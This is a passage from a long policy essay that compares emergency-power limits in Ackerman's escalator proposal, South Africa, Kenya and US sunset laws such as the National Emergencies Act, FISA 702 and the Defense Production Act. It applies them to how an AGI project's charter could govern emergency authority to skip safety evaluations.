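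Ackerman designed the scheme for attacks that a government would survive. He leaves open whether an escalator suits a war, and he concedes that something close to a blank cheque may be a plausible response to a threat to the state's existence. The leaders of an AGI project might well say that losing the race would mean national defeat or human extinction. That claim would come from the leaders themselves, and if it were right, much of Ackerman's argument for strict limits would no longer apply.

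### Repeal by a simple majority

Amending the American constitution is so hard that Ackerman proposed an ordinary statute instead. In 2006 he expanded the plan into a book, *Before the Next Attack*. Cole, reviewing it in The New York Review of Books, pointed out that one Congress cannot bind the next. If 21 per cent of the Senate refuses an extension, the majority can repeal the supermajority requirement or pass another law that gives the president the same powers or wider ones. The president, who wants those powers, will sign it. Minow (2006) makes the same objection in *The Constitution as Black Box During National Emergencies*.

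Ackerman anticipated this. He imagines a motion to extend an emergency that fails in the Senate despite a 75 to 25 vote in favor, after which the angry majority tries to repeal the whole framework. He thinks some of the 75 would hesitate, because they would be voting to destroy a safeguard that Congress had built in calmer times. If the framework survived one or two such attempts, it would become harder to attack. If it was repealed, the repeal would be a warning to the Supreme Court to look closely at whatever came next. He would also have the statute instruct courts to apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding form of review, to any new powers that Congress grants during an emergency.

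Cole sees no legal basis for that instruction, since a later statute overrides an earlier one. He seems to be right about the law, and Ackerman's answer is mostly about politics. Some legislators would plausibly vote to extend an emergency but refuse to discard the rules to do so. Nobody has tested how many would. Ackerman admits that a panicking majority might repeal the statute or pass a "supplementary" law that gets around it.

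The objection loses most of its force when a simple majority cannot change the escalator, as with South Africa's 60 per cent rule, which is in its constitution. Another solution is to require a supermajority to change the escalator. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, had argued that Congress could entrench its voting rules in this way, but Ackerman rejects that reading of the US constitution. An AGI project writing its own charter would have more freedom, and could require the same large majority to amend the escalator as to renew the emergency at the highest step.

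A leader may not need to repeal anything if other powers achieve the same end. Cole lists thirteen kinds of measure that the Bush administration took after September 2001, including wiretaps without warrants, secret detention centres and torture, and sees no reason why a 45-day detention power would have prevented any of them. Ackerman replies that the new statute should repeal any older powers that compete with it, because a president will never ask for emergency powers unless all his ordinary powers together amount to significantly less. A chief executive who could already waive safety tests under a company's ordinary policy would have just as little reason to ask the board to vote for emergency authority.

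### Hidden facts and lasting fear

Minow doubts that the legislators would know enough to vote well. She observes that the public learned about the Bush administration's secret prisons and domestic surveillance from journalists and leaks rather than congressional oversight. She sees little reason to think that any administration would be open with Congress, or that opposition members would press it hard. The Democrats resisted the surveillance programme only weakly, and Arlen Specter, a Republican senator, questioned it at least as much as they did.

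Her evidence comes from a Congress without Ackerman's rules. The president's party controlled both houses, and the opposition had no right to run the committees or see all the documents, so the rules might have helped. Ackerman would also let the courts enforce the legislators' demands if the executive abused its control of information. But the rules cannot make timid people brave, and officials can defeat a right to see a document by concealing that it exists, so protecting staff who report concealment probably matters as much as the committee's formal powers.

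Minow also questions the assumption that fear fades. Almost five years after the attacks, Congress renewed the Patriot Act and made most of its temporary powers permanent. If support for an emergency stays above 80 per cent, the escalator will not end it. Ackerman more or less accepts this, writing that if no significant minority of citizens will back the legislators who say no, no institution will save them in the long run.

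Rising majorities might even make things worse. Tribe and Gudridge cited research by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein to suggest that a dominant opinion can overwhelm the doubters in a group and push it to an extreme. Ackerman answers that the research concerned juries, whose members are new to making such decisions and deliberate in isolation, while experienced politicians hear from competing interests all day. He adds that if large majorities really reinforced themselves in this way, requiring two-thirds of Congress to override a president's veto ought to make overrides more likely. This is a fair defence of the escalator in a legislature, but a small board that meets in private may be closer to a jury.

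The argument about fear stems from a disagreement about what kind of problem terrorism is. Minow thinks it is a chronic danger, so "emergency" is the wrong word for it, and Cole asks why a permanent threat should call for only temporary powers. Ackerman intends the state of emergency to cover the confused months after an attack, when the security services do not know whom to look for, and not the threat as a whole. An AGI race could also last for years. If a project's leaders still needed to skip a safety test after several renewals, they would have a reason to propose a permanent rule change and defend it openly.

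### Whether frightened politicians could build it

In *Self-Defeating Proposals*, Vermeule (2006) argues that Ackerman's own diagnosis rules out his prescription. A tension of this kind is easy to see in Ackerman's essay. If politicians in a panic give the executive whatever it asks for, it is not obvious why they would pass a law to restrain themselves, leave it in place during the next panic, and obey it when they lose a vote.

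Ackerman argues that legislators should write the rules during a calm period, when they can foresee their own panic and prepare for it. Cole doubts that they would, because Congress does nothing substantial until events force it to. After an attack, Congress is under pressure to act badly. Ackerman admits that Congress might turn his bill into a broad licence for abuse, and says that after another attack it would be better to postpone the whole subject. In 2004 he hoped that the Supreme Court would reject the president's claim that he could detain people on his own authority, which would force the president to bargain with Congress.

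That bargain did not produce an escalator. In the first year of Donald Trump's presidency, Literary Hub's *The President Has Too Much Power to Make War* was still urging Congress to create a statutory framework, and described the moment as perhaps the last realistic chance to take the question seriously. So the practical version of the objection has held up well in the United States, but it doesn't show that an escalator would fail once adopted. Adopting one might be easier for a new AGI project, since its founders could do so before they knew who would want the emergency powers or who would have to vote on them.

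### Making abuse respectable

Other critics think a well-designed emergency law could do harm even if it worked. Tribe and Gudridge start with *Korematsu*, the 1944 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in dissent that the ruling would do more lasting damage than the removal, because it established a principle that later governments could use like "a loaded weapon". Tribe and Gudridge fear that a separate emergency constitution would create periods in which people could do terrible things without feeling responsible for them. They also fear that courts would afterwards treat the period as an exception and forget it, losing the memory of past wrongs that helps hold courts to constitutional principles.

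Ackerman thinks ordinary courts are more likely to cause the damage Jackson feared. In a crisis they lower their standards while pretending not to, and the weak precedents then apply in normal times as well. If the law openly limits the lower standard to emergencies, it is harder for that standard to spread. He also denies that anybody would forget what had happened, since the inquest and the lawsuits would bring it out. Tribe and Gudridge predict that Congress would amend the framework after each new attack to protect fewer rights. Ackerman replies that people the authorities had mistreated would appear at the inquest and push for more protection.

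Cole finds that mass detention did not work the three times the United States tried it. The government rounded up thousands of foreigners after a series of bombings in 1919 and found none who were involved in the bombings. It interned 110,000 people of Japanese descent during the Second World War and found no spies among them. It detained more than 5,000 foreign nationals in the two years after September 2001, and by 2006 none had been convicted of a terrorist offence. Ackerman replies that past failures do not prove that a short, well-regulated round-up would fail, and that catching even a few key people could prevent a second attack.

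An escalator does not settle that dispute, because it limits how long a power lasts but does not determine whether the power was a good idea. It could even make a bad power easier to grant. Directors who would refuse a permanent exemption from bioweapons tests might agree to one that expires in two months, and the project could do a lot of damage in that time.

Posner and Vermeule go further and doubt that emergency powers work like a ratchet, tightening in each crisis and never fully loosening. If they are right, escalating majorities have less to fix. American history gives them some support. President Gerald Ford withdrew the order behind the Japanese American internment in 1976, and Congress voted to compensate the survivors in 1988. The Supreme Court began to undo its harsh anti-communist rulings of the early 1950s within a few years. Ackerman accepts that such recoveries happen, but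 they can take decades, and he expected the next attack to come before the recovery was complete.

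## South Africa's escalator and the law used in its place

South Africa's constitution required a rising majority to extend a state of emergency eight years before Ackerman published his proposal. Under section 37 of the 1996 constitution, a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, extends it. The first extension needs the votes of a majority of the Assembly's members, and each later one needs 60 per cent. No extension can last more than three months, and the Assembly must hold a public debate before each vote.

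When Covid-19 reached South Africa in March 2020, the government used an ordinary disaster law instead of section 37 to impose one of the world's stricter lockdowns. The law let a minister renew her own powers every month without parliament's approval, and she did so for two years.

### Section 37 and Kenya's article 58

The apartheid government could declare an emergency for up to a year and then declare another. It imposed a nationwide emergency in June 1986 and renewed it every June until 1990, and the police detained tens of thousands of people without trial. The majority of South Africa's Constitutional Court, in *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs and Others* (2026), recalls that these emergencies came with serious human rights violations and that the courts could do little to protect people. Given that history, the majority is not surprised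 that the constitution makes an emergency so hard to declare.

Section 37 limits more than an emergency's length. The president can declare an emergency only if something threatens the life of the nation and the declaration is necessary to restore peace and order. Courts can strike down the declaration, any extension and any measure that follows from it. The government may override some rights as far as the emergency strictly requires, but never the rights to life and dignity. The State of Emergency Act of 1997 also lets the Assembly cancel individual emergency regulations. It forbids the president to use such regulations to change who sits in parliament, when it meets or what powers it has. This protection, which the Romans lacked against the decemvirs, should keep the Assembly in place to vote on renewal.

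Article 58 of Kenya's 2010 constitution follows the same design with shorter periods and larger majorities. The table is based on 400 members for South Africa and 349 for Kenya, excluding the Kenyan speaker.

| | South Africa, section 37 | Kenya, article 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Time before any vote | 21 days | 14 days |
| First extension | Majority of members | Two-thirds of members |
| Later extensions | 60 per cent | Three-quarters |
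| Longest extension | Three months | Two months |
| Refusals that defeat the first extension | 200 | 117 |
| Refusals that defeat a later one | 161 | 88 |

In both countries, the required majority stops rising at the second extension, and South Africa's stays well below Ackerman's 80 per cent. The two countries differ more in the first extension vote. A South African government with an ordinary majority can win it without other parties and keep its emergency powers for nearly four months, while a Kenyan government will usually need opposition votes within two weeks.

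Neither escalator appears ever to have come to a vote. No South African president is known to have declared an emergency under section 37, even during the deadly riots of July 2021, when President Cyril Ramaphosa sent in soldiers. Kenya has no known declaration under article 58 either, and it imposed its Covid curfew under its Public Order Act. So nobody knows from experience whether legislators would hold out against a government that was a few votes short. But there is a detailed record of South Africa's government using a different law when an escalator was available.

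### Two years of monthly renewals

On 15 March 2020 Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, the minister responsible for local government, declared a national state of disaster under the Disaster Management Act of 2002. The Act does have a trigger. The head of the national disaster centre must first classify the event as a national disaster, and the minister can then make a declaration if existing law is inadequate or if "special circumstances", which the Act does not define, call for one. The declaration lapses after three months unless the minister first extends it, which she can do a month at a time, as many times as she likes.

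This is a sunset clause in form, but the person who holds the power also renews it. She has to sign a notice every month to keep it, which is a much weaker check than having to persuade somebody else.

The powers were very broad. When the lockdown began on 26 March, people had to stay at home, schools closed, and the minister banned nearly all gatherings except funerals. Shops could not sell alcohol, tobacco or hot cooked food. Soldiers helped the police enforce the rules, and the police arrested thousands of people for breaking them. Officials moved thousands of residents out of crowded informal settlements, which reminded some residents of apartheid's forced removals. At the end of April the minister introduced five alert levels and began to ease the restrictions, though at first people could exercise outdoors only between six and nine in the morning, within five kilometres of home.

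According to NEASA (2021), an employers' association, the declaration was due to lapse on 15 June 2020, but the minister extended it. She kept extending it until the government ended the state of disaster at midnight on 4 April 2022. Counting one a month from June 2020, she made 22 extensions, and the Assembly voted on none of them.

A state of emergency under section 37 lasting the same two years would have required at least eight votes. The first, in early April 2020, would have needed a simple majority, and the other seven would have needed 60 per cent. The governing African National Congress (ANC) had 230 of the 400 seats, enough for the first vote but ten short of the 240 needed from July onwards, so it would have needed another party's support every three months. The Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), a party to its left with 44 seats, could have supplied the votes and might have asked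 for something in return.

So it is far from certain that the escalator would have ended the lockdown sooner. It would have forced the government to bargain, and to defend the restrictions in a public debate before each vote. But the first vote at 60 per cent would have come in early July 2020, when the first wave of infections was close to its peak, and 161 members could have ended the restrictions immediately. Because the danger returns when a lockdown lapses, it is more like a stopping power than an accelerating one. An opponent of escalators could reasonably argue that South Africa was better off without one that month.

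### Why the government called it a disaster

The government explained its choice of law mainly through its lawyers, after the opposition took it to court. The Supreme Court of Appeal summarised their case in *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs* (2024). They argued that an emergency is for the direst circumstances, when the life of the nation is at stake and the government has to restore peace and order. A disaster may kill many people without causing disorder. If that reading of section 37 is right, declaring an emergency over Covid might have been unlawful, however willing the government was to face the votes.

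They also argued that the government did not need to suspend anyone's rights. South African law distinguishes between limiting a right and derogating from it. The government can limit a right at any time if a court would find the limit reasonable and justifiable, given its purpose, its extent and whether something milder would have worked. Derogation allows the government, during an emergency, to defend a measure that fails this test by showing that the emergency strictly requires it. The lawyers said the disaster regulations only limited rights, so anyone could challenge them in the usual way.

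People challenged the lockdown rules in court, and some won. The Supreme Court of Appeal found no rational basis for the exercise hours, or for letting shops sell cold chicken but not hot chicken. In 2022 it also found the tobacco ban unjustified, but the government had lifted the ban in August 2020. These rulings are a real difference from the 1980s, when courts gave people little protection, but smokers and tobacco companies didn't get theirs until almost two years after the ban ended.

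Another argument was that parliament makes laws slowly and a disaster may require a faster response. This is a good reason to let a minister act first, but a poor one for avoiding section 37, which gives the government three weeks before anyone votes.

None of this shows that ministers chose the disaster law to escape the escalator. In March 2020 the opposition parties broadly supported a lockdown, and the ANC could have won the first vote without them. Pieter Groenewald, who led the small Freedom Front Plus party, suggested in *The Disaster Management Amendment Bill, 2020* (Groenewald, 2021) that the government might have avoided the word "emergency" partly because it would remind people of the brutal emergencies of the 1980s. The head of the country's Human Rights Commission made a similar remark. If they are right, the history that led South Africans to put strict limits on emergencies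 also made their leaders reluctant to declare one, and the limits did not apply during the pandemic.

### The case in the courts

The Democratic Alliance (DA), then the largest opposition party, sued in May 2020, arguing mainly that the disaster law let the government create something very close to a state of emergency without the controls in section 37. The DA accepted that the minister had to be able to act at once, but it wanted the Assembly to be able to cancel her declaration, regulations and extensions afterwards, as it can cancel regulations during a state of emergency. The High Court rejected the claim by two judges to one in March 2021.

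On 30 April 2024 the Supreme Court of Appeal rejected it too, by four to one. The majority listed ten constraints on the minister, including that she had to consult her colleagues and that her measures had to be necessary, which a court could check. The majority also read a necessity requirement into each monthly extension. They noted that parliament's committees had questioned ministers throughout the pandemic and that nothing in the Act prevented this.

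Judge Tati Makgoka dissented. The majority had approved a 2020 High Court ruling that rejected a similar challenge by the Freedom Front Plus on the ground that disasters and emergencies are different in law. Makgoka thought that ruling had misunderstood the argument. Both parties were saying that the minister could reach much the same result more easily by declaring a disaster, not that the two were the same. He compared the powers and found that detention without trial was almost the only one she lacked. Committee hearings did not reassure him, because the Act did not require them. A future parliament friendlier to the government might not hold any, and the country could then remain in an unlawful state of disaster until a court ended it.

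The Constitutional Court gave the final judgment on 27 February 2026, nearly six years after the DA sued. It dismissed the appeal by six to three.

Justice Leona Theron wrote for the majority. In her view, a state of emergency needs special controls because, unlike a state of disaster, it can suspend rights. She found that the constitution never obliges parliament to keep a veto over regulations that it has allowed a minister to make. Parliament may give itself such a veto, and has done so in a few statutes. Even the Assembly's power to cancel emergency regulations comes from the 1997 statute, not from section 37. The DA was therefore asking the court to impose a tighter control on disasters than the constitution imposes on emergencies.

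That last point is strong for regulations but weaker for extensions, because section 37 requires a vote to extend an emergency, and the DA wanted the Assembly to have a say over extensions as well. There the majority has to rely on the distinction between suspending rights and limiting them. That distinction matters a great deal in court, but it probably mattered less to people arrested for breaking curfew.

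Justice Zukisa Tshiqi, writing for the minority, did not accept that the state of disaster was a disguised state of emergency. But she would have struck down part of the law because the minister was making the kind of rules parliament normally makes, on matters that affected everyone's rights, and parliament had kept no way to overrule the minister. Courts could not fill that gap, because they decide whether a measure is lawful, and most elected representatives may oppose a lawful measure.

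The minority would have given parliament 24 months to fix the law. In the meantime the minister would have had to put her regulations before the Assembly, which could have cancelled them by resolution. Because the minority lost, none of this has force, and the court did not order parliament to do anything.

Even a win for the DA would not have produced an escalator. Critics would still have needed a majority to cancel the measures, just as they did to repeal them, and in 2020 the ANC could have defeated any such motion with its own 230 seats. Under section 37, by contrast, 161 members could have ended the measures by refusing to renew them.

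### A bill to copy the escalator

Two opposition politicians tried to close the gap by legislation. Brink (2021), in *Notice of Intention to Introduce a Private Member’s Bill*, announced a DA bill to amend the disaster law. The bill that reached a vote was the Freedom Front Plus's *Disaster Management Amendment Bill* (Groenewald, 2021), which copied the whole timetable of section 37. A state of disaster would have ended after 21 days unless a majority of the Assembly extended it. Every later extension would have needed 60 per cent, and no extension could have lasted more than three months. Provincial legislatures and town councils would have followed the same rules for their own disasters.

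The minister opposed the change, as HeraldLIVE's *New bill seeks to limit Dlamini-Zuma's power on the state of disaster* (2021) reported. The parliamentary committee that oversaw her department rejected the bill in March 2022. Brink (2022), in *ConCourt will now have to check government's lockdown powers*, complained that ANC members had voted it down with the EFF's help, although most public comments had favoured reform. According to a statement from the Parliament of South Africa (2022), the committee rejected the bill because existing oversight was good enough and the Assembly would violate the separation of powers by taking over decisions about extending states of disaster.

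The second reason is hard to defend, because the constitution gives the Assembly exactly this decision in an emergency. The Constitutional Court's majority also later wrote that parliament could reserve a veto over declarations of disaster.

The full Assembly rejected the bill on 2 June 2022, two months after the state of disaster had ended. The National Assembly of South Africa's *Minutes of Proceedings of National Assembly* (2022) record 182 votes against proceeding with it, from the ANC, the EFF and the small Good party, and 78 in favour. Those 182 votes would have fallen short of the 201 needed even for a first extension under section 37, because no vote was cast for 140 of the 400 seats. The three parties would presumably have brought in more members if a lockdown had depended on it. Still, when a threshold counts every member, even a government with plenty of allies has to get enough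 of them to turn up and vote.

The ANC and the EFF held 274 seats between them, well over 60 per cent, so by voting together they could have met every threshold in the bill they were rejecting. They may have rejected it because they believed what they said about the separation of powers, or because the ANC did not want to depend on a rival. Either way, the majority that benefited from the looser law would also have had to tighten it, so it is better to look for such gaps before anyone has used one.

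### When the easier power is still available

South Africa's strict limits applied only to a state of emergency, and the government could close schools, send out soldiers and keep people at home without declaring one. Strict limits on one power can lead its holder to use a less restricted one, even without a bad motive. The second power may be quicker to use, safer in court or less alarming in name. Whatever the reason, people lose the protection of the limits.

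An AGI project could easily repeat this. Suppose its charter lets only the board grant emergency authority to skip a safety evaluation, and requires a larger majority for each renewal. Suppose an older policy also lets the head of research approve an "expedited review" for thirty days at a time. When a rival announces a breakthrough, the head of research signs an expedited review, and signs another a month later. The staff hear that the review is going faster, but nobody is doing the evaluation. The escalator is still in the charter, but the board never votes, so the larger majorities are never required.

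Ackerman proposed repealing competing powers. That would be difficult in a company that needs some flexibility every week, since evaluations run late for routine reasons such as broken test equipment. A drafter could instead define emergency authority by its effect, as Makgoka wanted the court to do. For example, any decision that lets a model go into wider use without a required evaluation could count as emergency authority, whatever the policy behind it is called. A late evaluation would not trigger this rule as long as wider use was delayed until the evaluation was finished.

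Theron's judgment contains the best argument against this approach. She pointed out that many ordinary statutes, on subjects from animal disease to immigration, let ministers make rules that restrict rights, and she saw no principle in the minority's reasoning for deciding which of them would need a veto. An AGI project should find it easier to draw the line because it has far fewer checks to protect and can list them by name. The list would still miss some, particularly checks invented after the charter was written.

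Time spent under the looser power could also count as time under the stricter one. If a project had spent two months under expedited reviews without an evaluation, its first request to the board would need the majority that applies after two months of emergency authority. Waiting would then not lower the majority the leaders needed, although they would still have had two months under the looser power.

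The trigger also needs care. Section 37 requires a threat to the life of the nation and a need to restore order, and the government's lawyers could plausibly say that a pandemic did not qualify. If a project can declare an emergency only after a disaster on the scale Ackerman had in mind, its leaders will handle many serious but smaller crises under whatever other rules they have. A lower trigger would bring more of these crises under the escalator, but it would also lead to more declared emergencies. That trade-off may be worth making for accelerating powers, provided the first period is short and the board actually votes at the end of it.

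## Expiring emergency powers in the United States since 1976

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president extends it. The president can do so every year without a vote in Congress, much as a South African minister renewed her own disaster powers every month for two years.

Some surveillance powers and most of the Defense Production Act depend more on Congress, because they end on a fixed date unless Congress renews them. A government-led AGI project might use the Act to get priority for chips and cloud computing. Congress nearly always votes to renew, but it has let a few powers lapse, most recently in June 2026.

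### Emergencies that presidents renew themselves

The 1976 Act began as an effort to end outdated emergencies. According to Little, a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four still in effect, the oldest being Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. The Act ended all four, required presidents to give public notice of new emergencies, and gave Congress a way to end an emergency before its one-year term ended. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* points out that the Act did not define the powers that a declaration unlocks. Those are scattered through many other laws, including one on dumping garbage at sea.

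At first Congress could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which takes a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court decided *INS v. Chadha*, a case about a statute that let either house of Congress overrule an immigration judge's decision to let someone remain in the country. The House of Representatives had used it against Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. The Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only through a measure that both houses pass and the president has a chance to veto.

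Under *Chadha*, Congress could end an emergency only with a measure that passed both houses and went to the president. A concurrent resolution does not go to the president, so in 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Weitzman argues in *Back to Good* that the courts could read *Chadha* more narrowly and allow the old procedure, though he accepts that the Supreme Court probably would not.

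Because of the veto, Congress in practice needs two-thirds of each house to end an emergency. The table shows how many votes each side needs if every member votes. It includes the ARTICLE ONE Act (a bill that would end an emergency after 30 days unless both houses approved it) and Ackerman's escalator at its highest step.

| Rule | Votes that end the emergency | Votes that keep it |
|---|---|---|
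| National Emergencies Act, 1976 | 218 representatives and 51 senators | 218 representatives or 50 senators |
| The same Act since 1985, after a veto | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 146 representatives or 34 senators |
| ARTICLE ONE Act | 218 representatives or 50 senators | 218 representatives and 51 senators |
| Ackerman's escalator at 80 per cent | 88 representatives or 21 senators | 348 representatives and 80 senators |

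Current law requires a supermajority in Congress to end an emergency that the president wants to keep, so a president can continue one with the support of 34 senators, however long it has lasted. Ackerman's rule would instead require a supermajority to continue an emergency, reaching 80 senators by the sixth month.

On 15 February 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency at the Mexican border, after Congress had repeatedly refused to fund his wall there. He told reporters that he could have built the wall over a longer period but would "rather do it much faster". By mid-March the House had voted by 245 to 182, and the Senate by 59 to 41, to end the emergency. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Both houses passed another resolution in September. He vetoed that too, and the Senate failed to override him.

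Under the 1976 procedure, President Donald Trump's border wall emergency would have ended after four weeks, but it lasted 23 months, until President Joe Biden ended it on his first day in office. According to Weitzman, Trump funded the wall by taking $3.6 billion from 127 military construction projects in 2019 and another $7.2 billion from the Pentagon's budget in 2020. The Supreme Court had agreed to hear a challenge but cancelled the argument after Biden took office.

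An AGI company could put the 1976 procedure in its charter, because *Chadha* restricts Congress, not company boards. A simple majority of directors could then end emergency authority at any time, unless a chief executive with enough shares replaced them first.

### Renewal as routine

The number of national emergencies keeps growing. Aftergood (2019) reported in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* that there were 34 in October 2019. The Preamble's more recent count is 48. Lonsdorf (2025) reported in *President Trump is declaring national emergencies faster than any other president* that Trump was using them for tariffs, fossil fuel production and the border wall.

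The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists each emergency declared under the act and what became of it. Presidents declared 33 between November 1979 and mid-September 2001, and nine of those were still in force in June 2026. The oldest blocks Iranian government property and dates from the hostage crisis of 1979. The emergency President George W. Bush declared three days after the September 11 attacks is also still in force.

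Only one of those 33 is listed as having expired because a president did not renew it before its year ended. It concerned Russian property connected with uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons, and a newer emergency already protected the same property. In 2018 the White House renewed another Iran emergency two months late, but it has still continued.

The late renewal is minor, but it shows that an expiry date does little if everyone keeps acting as if the powers were still in force. If an AGI project's emergency authority gives someone access to a model or permission to skip a test, the software that grants these privileges could revoke them on the expiry date, without anyone having to notice the lapse or complain about it.

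Courts have done more to limit what presidents do in an emergency than to end one. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the legal basis for most American economic sanctions, does not authorise tariffs. The same day, Trump issued an order ending certain tariff actions. According to the Brennan Center's list, this order modified the Iran emergency of 1995, and ten days later he renewed that emergency for another year.

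The ARTICLE ONE Act would avoid the problem in *Chadha*, because an emergency would end if Congress did nothing, and the president cannot veto inaction. The bill had 18 Republican co-sponsors in the Senate in 2019, and a Senate committee approved it by voice vote. But it would have exempted emergencies under the sanctions law, which made up 31 of the 34 then in force. The Congressional Budget Office also expected Congress to approve most new declarations, although they might be fewer or shorter.

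No bill of this kind has become law. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (April 2026) was still calling on Congress and the courts to rein in the president. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (May 2026) made a similar appeal in *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*. One obstacle is that the president, who benefits from the present rules, could veto such a bill.

### Surveillance powers with a deadline

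When Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, it set sixteen of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. As the date approached, a group of senators blocked a renewal they thought had too few safeguards, and Congress extended the powers twice for a few weeks while it negotiated. The resulting law, enacted in March 2006, made fourteen of the sixteen permanent. In exchange, the critics got audits by the Justice Department's inspector general and a right for companies to challenge secret demands for their records.

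The two powers that stayed temporary were roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, and section 215, which let the FBI obtain business records and other "tangible things". Congress had added a third temporary power in 2004 to cover "lone wolf" suspects, meaning foreigners with no known link to a terrorist group.

Congress renewed these powers several times between 2009 and 2011 with little change. During those years the National Security Agency (NSA) was secretly using section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Many of the legislators who voted did not know this, so the sunset clauses forced Congress to vote but did not ensure that its members understood what they were renewing.

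Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. When section 215 next came up for renewal, in 2015, its supporters could no longer get a simple extension through the Senate. The powers lapsed on 1 June. The next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored them but ended the bulk collection of phone records. The leak probably mattered more than the deadline, and a federal appeals court had also just ruled that section 215 did not permit the programme. But because section 215 was due to expire, the NSA's defenders could not block reform by doing nothing.

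In March 2020 the three powers lapsed again. Both houses had passed versions of a renewal by May, but Trump threatened a veto and the House dropped its effort. Congress still had not revived the powers five years later. For new investigations, the business records law reverted to its narrower pre-2001 version, which covered businesses such as hotels, car rental firms and storage companies.

### Section 702 and its first lapse

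Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let the NSA collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including their messages to and from Americans, without a warrant for each target. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

The 2024 renewal of Section 702 shows that bargaining before a deadline can widen a power as well as restrict it. Critics won a ban on FBI searches of the collected messages purely for evidence of ordinary crimes, but an amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Supporters of the programme won a wider definition of the companies that must help with the surveillance. Critics also secured a shorter renewal of two years, so the debate resumed in 2026.

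Congress moved the deadline for renewing Section 702 of FISA from April to 12 June 2026, but the renewal then stalled. On 5 June the Senate failed to take it up, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026) reported that the seven wanted changes to the programme. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension and left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Section 702 then expired for the first time.

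Some of the reasons FISA Section 702 expired had little to do with surveillance. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) reports that Democratic support for renewal collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames Trump's attempt to tie the renewal to a voting bill.

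An escalator would make accidents like this more common, because a higher threshold lets a smaller group with an unrelated grievance defeat a renewal. That may be tolerable for a power to skip safety tests, but it is another reason not to apply an escalator to a pause.

In November the Democrats won both houses of the next Congress. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, then proposed renewing Section 702 before the new members arrived in January by attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted it renewed by then. He predicted that the new Congress would pass "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden, who has long wanted a warrant requirement, told Sledge he had never felt so close to real reform.

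Both men expected the lapse to produce a narrower law but disagreed about whether to wait for it. The same could happen on an AGI project's board. If two sceptical directors are due to join in March, the chief executive has a good reason to ask for an extension in February. A charter could prevent this by allowing renewal votes only in the last few days before expiry and by keeping each extension short.

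### What a lapse leaves running

Section 702 expired in June 2026, but the surveillance did not stop. A special court approves the programme's rules for a year at a time, and Sledge notes that its existing orders allow collection until 17 March 2027, about nine months after the power expired. Legislators had warned for years about the dangers of a lapse, and CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that they still disagreed about what one would mean in practice.

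A savings clause allows some uses of a power to continue after the power expires. The Patriot Act's clause covers any foreign intelligence investigation that began before the expiry date, and any offence that began or took place before it. The FBI can therefore still use the powers that lapsed in 2020 in investigations that began before then. Some investigations of terrorist groups and foreign spies stay open for many years, and new suspects can turn up in them.

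There are good reasons for savings clauses. For example, cutting off a wiretap the moment the power behind it expires might ruin a lawful case. But such a clause can delay the actual end of a power by months or years, and it gives officials a reason to start as much as they can before the deadline.

In an AGI project, a savings clause would most obviously apply to a training run. Suppose the board lets the project start runs without the usual review for 60 days, and a savings clause allows any run in progress to finish. The project could start a six-month run on day 59 and train without review until about day 240. A drafter could instead require the project to save its work on the expiry date and pause the run until the review is complete. That would waste some computing time but would not destroy the model.

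By contrast, if the power to order a shutdown expires while a dangerous model is offline, the existing order should stay in force until the model passes a review. This kind of savings clause would have removed much of the risk in the imagined ten-day limit on the order against Anthropic's models.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act has had an expiry date from the start. When it first came up for renewal, in 1953, Congress let four of its seven titles lapse. Those four contained the powers to requisition property, fix prices and wages, settle labour disputes, and control consumer and real estate loans, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. This is the clearest case in this section of expiry ending emergency powers for good. It matters for AI because a president could use a requisition power to seize a data centre for an AGI project.

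Congress has renewed the rest of the Act at least 53 times. Some renewals did little more than extend the expiry date. Others gave the president more discretion, for example by broadening the definition of national defence, as the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* explains. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that a wartime law has turned into a general tool for intervening in the economy. In 2026 alone, Trump invoked it for munitions (Reuters, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains*, 2026) and for oil production (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). So regular renewal has not kept the Act narrow.

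The Defense Production Act lapsed in October 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026, and in December extended it to 30 September. A stopgap spending law then extended it to 11 December 2026.

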